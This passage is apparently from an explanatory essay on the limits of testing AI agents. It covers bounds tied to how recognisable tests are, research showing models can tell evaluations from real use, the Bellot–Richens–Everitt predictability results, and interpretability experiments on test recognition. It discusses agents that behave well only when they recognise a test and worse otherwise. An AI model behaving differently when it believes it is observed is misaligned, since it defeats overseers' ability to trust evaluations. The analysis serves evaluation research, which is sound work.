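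The conclusion follows almost immediately from the last assumption, and it does not establish how likely the second agent is. A developer may have good reasons to believe that nobody built such an agent and that training did not produce one. But the assumption is realistic for language models, since developers routinely train a single model to behave differently under different system prompts. Such an agent can also arise without any intention to deceive, if it has learned to rely on a cue that happens to be present in every test.

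Making tests resemble real use limits the problem. If an agent receives a single message, along with any cues, and its chance of failure depends only on that input, then its failure rate in real use is at most its failure rate in testing plus d. Here d is the largest difference, over all sets of inputs, between a set's probability in testing and its probability in real use. If a thousand test runs produce no failures and d is 0.02, this gives an upper bound of 2.3 percent.

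This d is also the advantage, as Brunet defines it, of the best possible judge who sees an input and has to say whether it comes from a test. If some judge is right 90 percent of the time, d is at least 0.8 and the bound is nearly useless. But d might still be large when a judge does no better than chance, because another judge might notice a cue that this one missed.

Joe Needham and colleagues tested language models as judges and reported in 2025 that leading models distinguished evaluation transcripts from transcripts of real use well above chance, though less accurately than people. A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave differently in one, but the result means that d was far from zero for those evaluations, so the bound on the failure rate gives little reassurance.

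### Predictions that assume a competent agent

Stronger assumptions about the agent make some predictions possible. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its internal model of cause and effect. It also assumes that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where people have observed it. The observer sees the results of every decision there, including the utility, but not the agent's internal model.

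In their example, a medical agent chooses between treatments 0 and 1. A blood-pressure indicator Z is 1 for some patients and 0 for others. Patients belong to five equally common types, which the observer cannot see.

| Type | Z | Treatment 0 helps | Treatment 1 helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 2 | 0 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0 | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0 | no | no |

Treatment 1 helps 60 percent of patients and treatment 0 helps 40 percent, so the agent chooses treatment 1. Suppose the agent then treats patients who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 for everyone. The data don't show how types 2, 3 and 5 would respond to the treatments with Z = 1. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that both fit the data perfectly. In one, treatment 1 would now help 80 percent of patients and treatment 0 would help 20 percent. In the other, treatment 1 would help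 40 percent and treatment 0 would help 80 percent. The agent's choice depends on which model it has, and an observer can't tell which from its past behaviour.

The data still limit how much better or worse than treatment 0 the agent can think treatment 1 is. Among the 40 percent of patients who already have Z = 1, treatment 1 helps all and treatment 0 helps half. This adds 0.2 to the difference in the share of all patients helped. The other 60 percent could contribute anything from −0.6 to 0.6, so the total difference lies between −0.4 and 0.8, and either treatment could be better.

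If 80 percent of patients already had Z = 1, with the same success rates among them, the known difference would be 0.4 and the unknown part could reduce it by at most 0.2. Treatment 1 would then be better in every model that fits the data, so an observer could predict that the agent would not choose treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* if the data rule out at least one decision in the new environment, and *strongly predictable* if they rule out all but one.

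Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the range further. But if the agent knows that part of its environment has changed and nobody specifies how, Bellot and colleagues prove that the data can't rule out any decision. Observations can't establish whether an agent believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that changing a person's group would not have changed the expected outcome. They can more easily limit the range of possible beliefs about harm. Since treatment 0 helps 40 percent of patients and treatment 1 fails 40 percent, between 0 and 40 percent of patients would benefit from treatment 0 but not from treatment 1.

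The assumption that observers can see the agent's utility is particularly important. Suppose the medical agent has learned its own measure of health, which shows success in at least 90 percent of the cases where the recorded measure does. The lower limit on treatment 1's advantage then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. With no known connection between the two measures, it falls to −1, so the data provide no information about the agent's choice.

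These results are compatible with the argument about recognisable tests because they cover only agents whose real objective has a known connection to the recorded one. An agent without that connection could do well in every test and still behave differently elsewhere. The predictions are only as reliable as the reasons for excluding such agents, and a good test record alone is not a sufficient reason.

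### Looking inside and limiting what is there

An evaluator with access to an agent's internals can distinguish agents that no test from outside can tell apart. For a finite control program, the evaluator can get the transition table from the code and use partition refinement to decide whether the program is equivalent to P. Even partial access helps, because 45 tests are enough to decide equivalence if the code shows that the program has only one extra bit of memory.

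A language model's weights determine its answer probabilities for every context, but there are far too many contexts to check, so researchers can instead study particular mechanisms. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) describes experiments that suppressed internal representations related to recognising tests. In some of these experiments, undesirable behaviour became more frequent. Such experiments can show that good behaviour depends partly on recognising the test, which scores from the original evaluation could not show. But a negative result would not show that the behaviour is independent of the test, because the model might represent the same information in a way the researchers had not found. Differences in internals may also be harmless, as they are between P and Q.

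A developer can also restrict the agent so that the tester's assumptions are true by design. The assistant H uses a language model only to classify messages as r, y or n, and a control program with P's table handles everything else. If each classification call starts with an empty context and receives only the current message, the model cannot count earlier messages or react to a secret sequence of them. The tester can then check the control program completely and apply the 3/N rule to the classifier for messages like those in the sample.

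A single message may still reveal that it is part of a test, so the developer would also have to make test messages resemble real ones. The restriction also makes the assistant less capable. If a user has asked about two files and then writes "yes, the older one", a classifier given only that message cannot identify the file.
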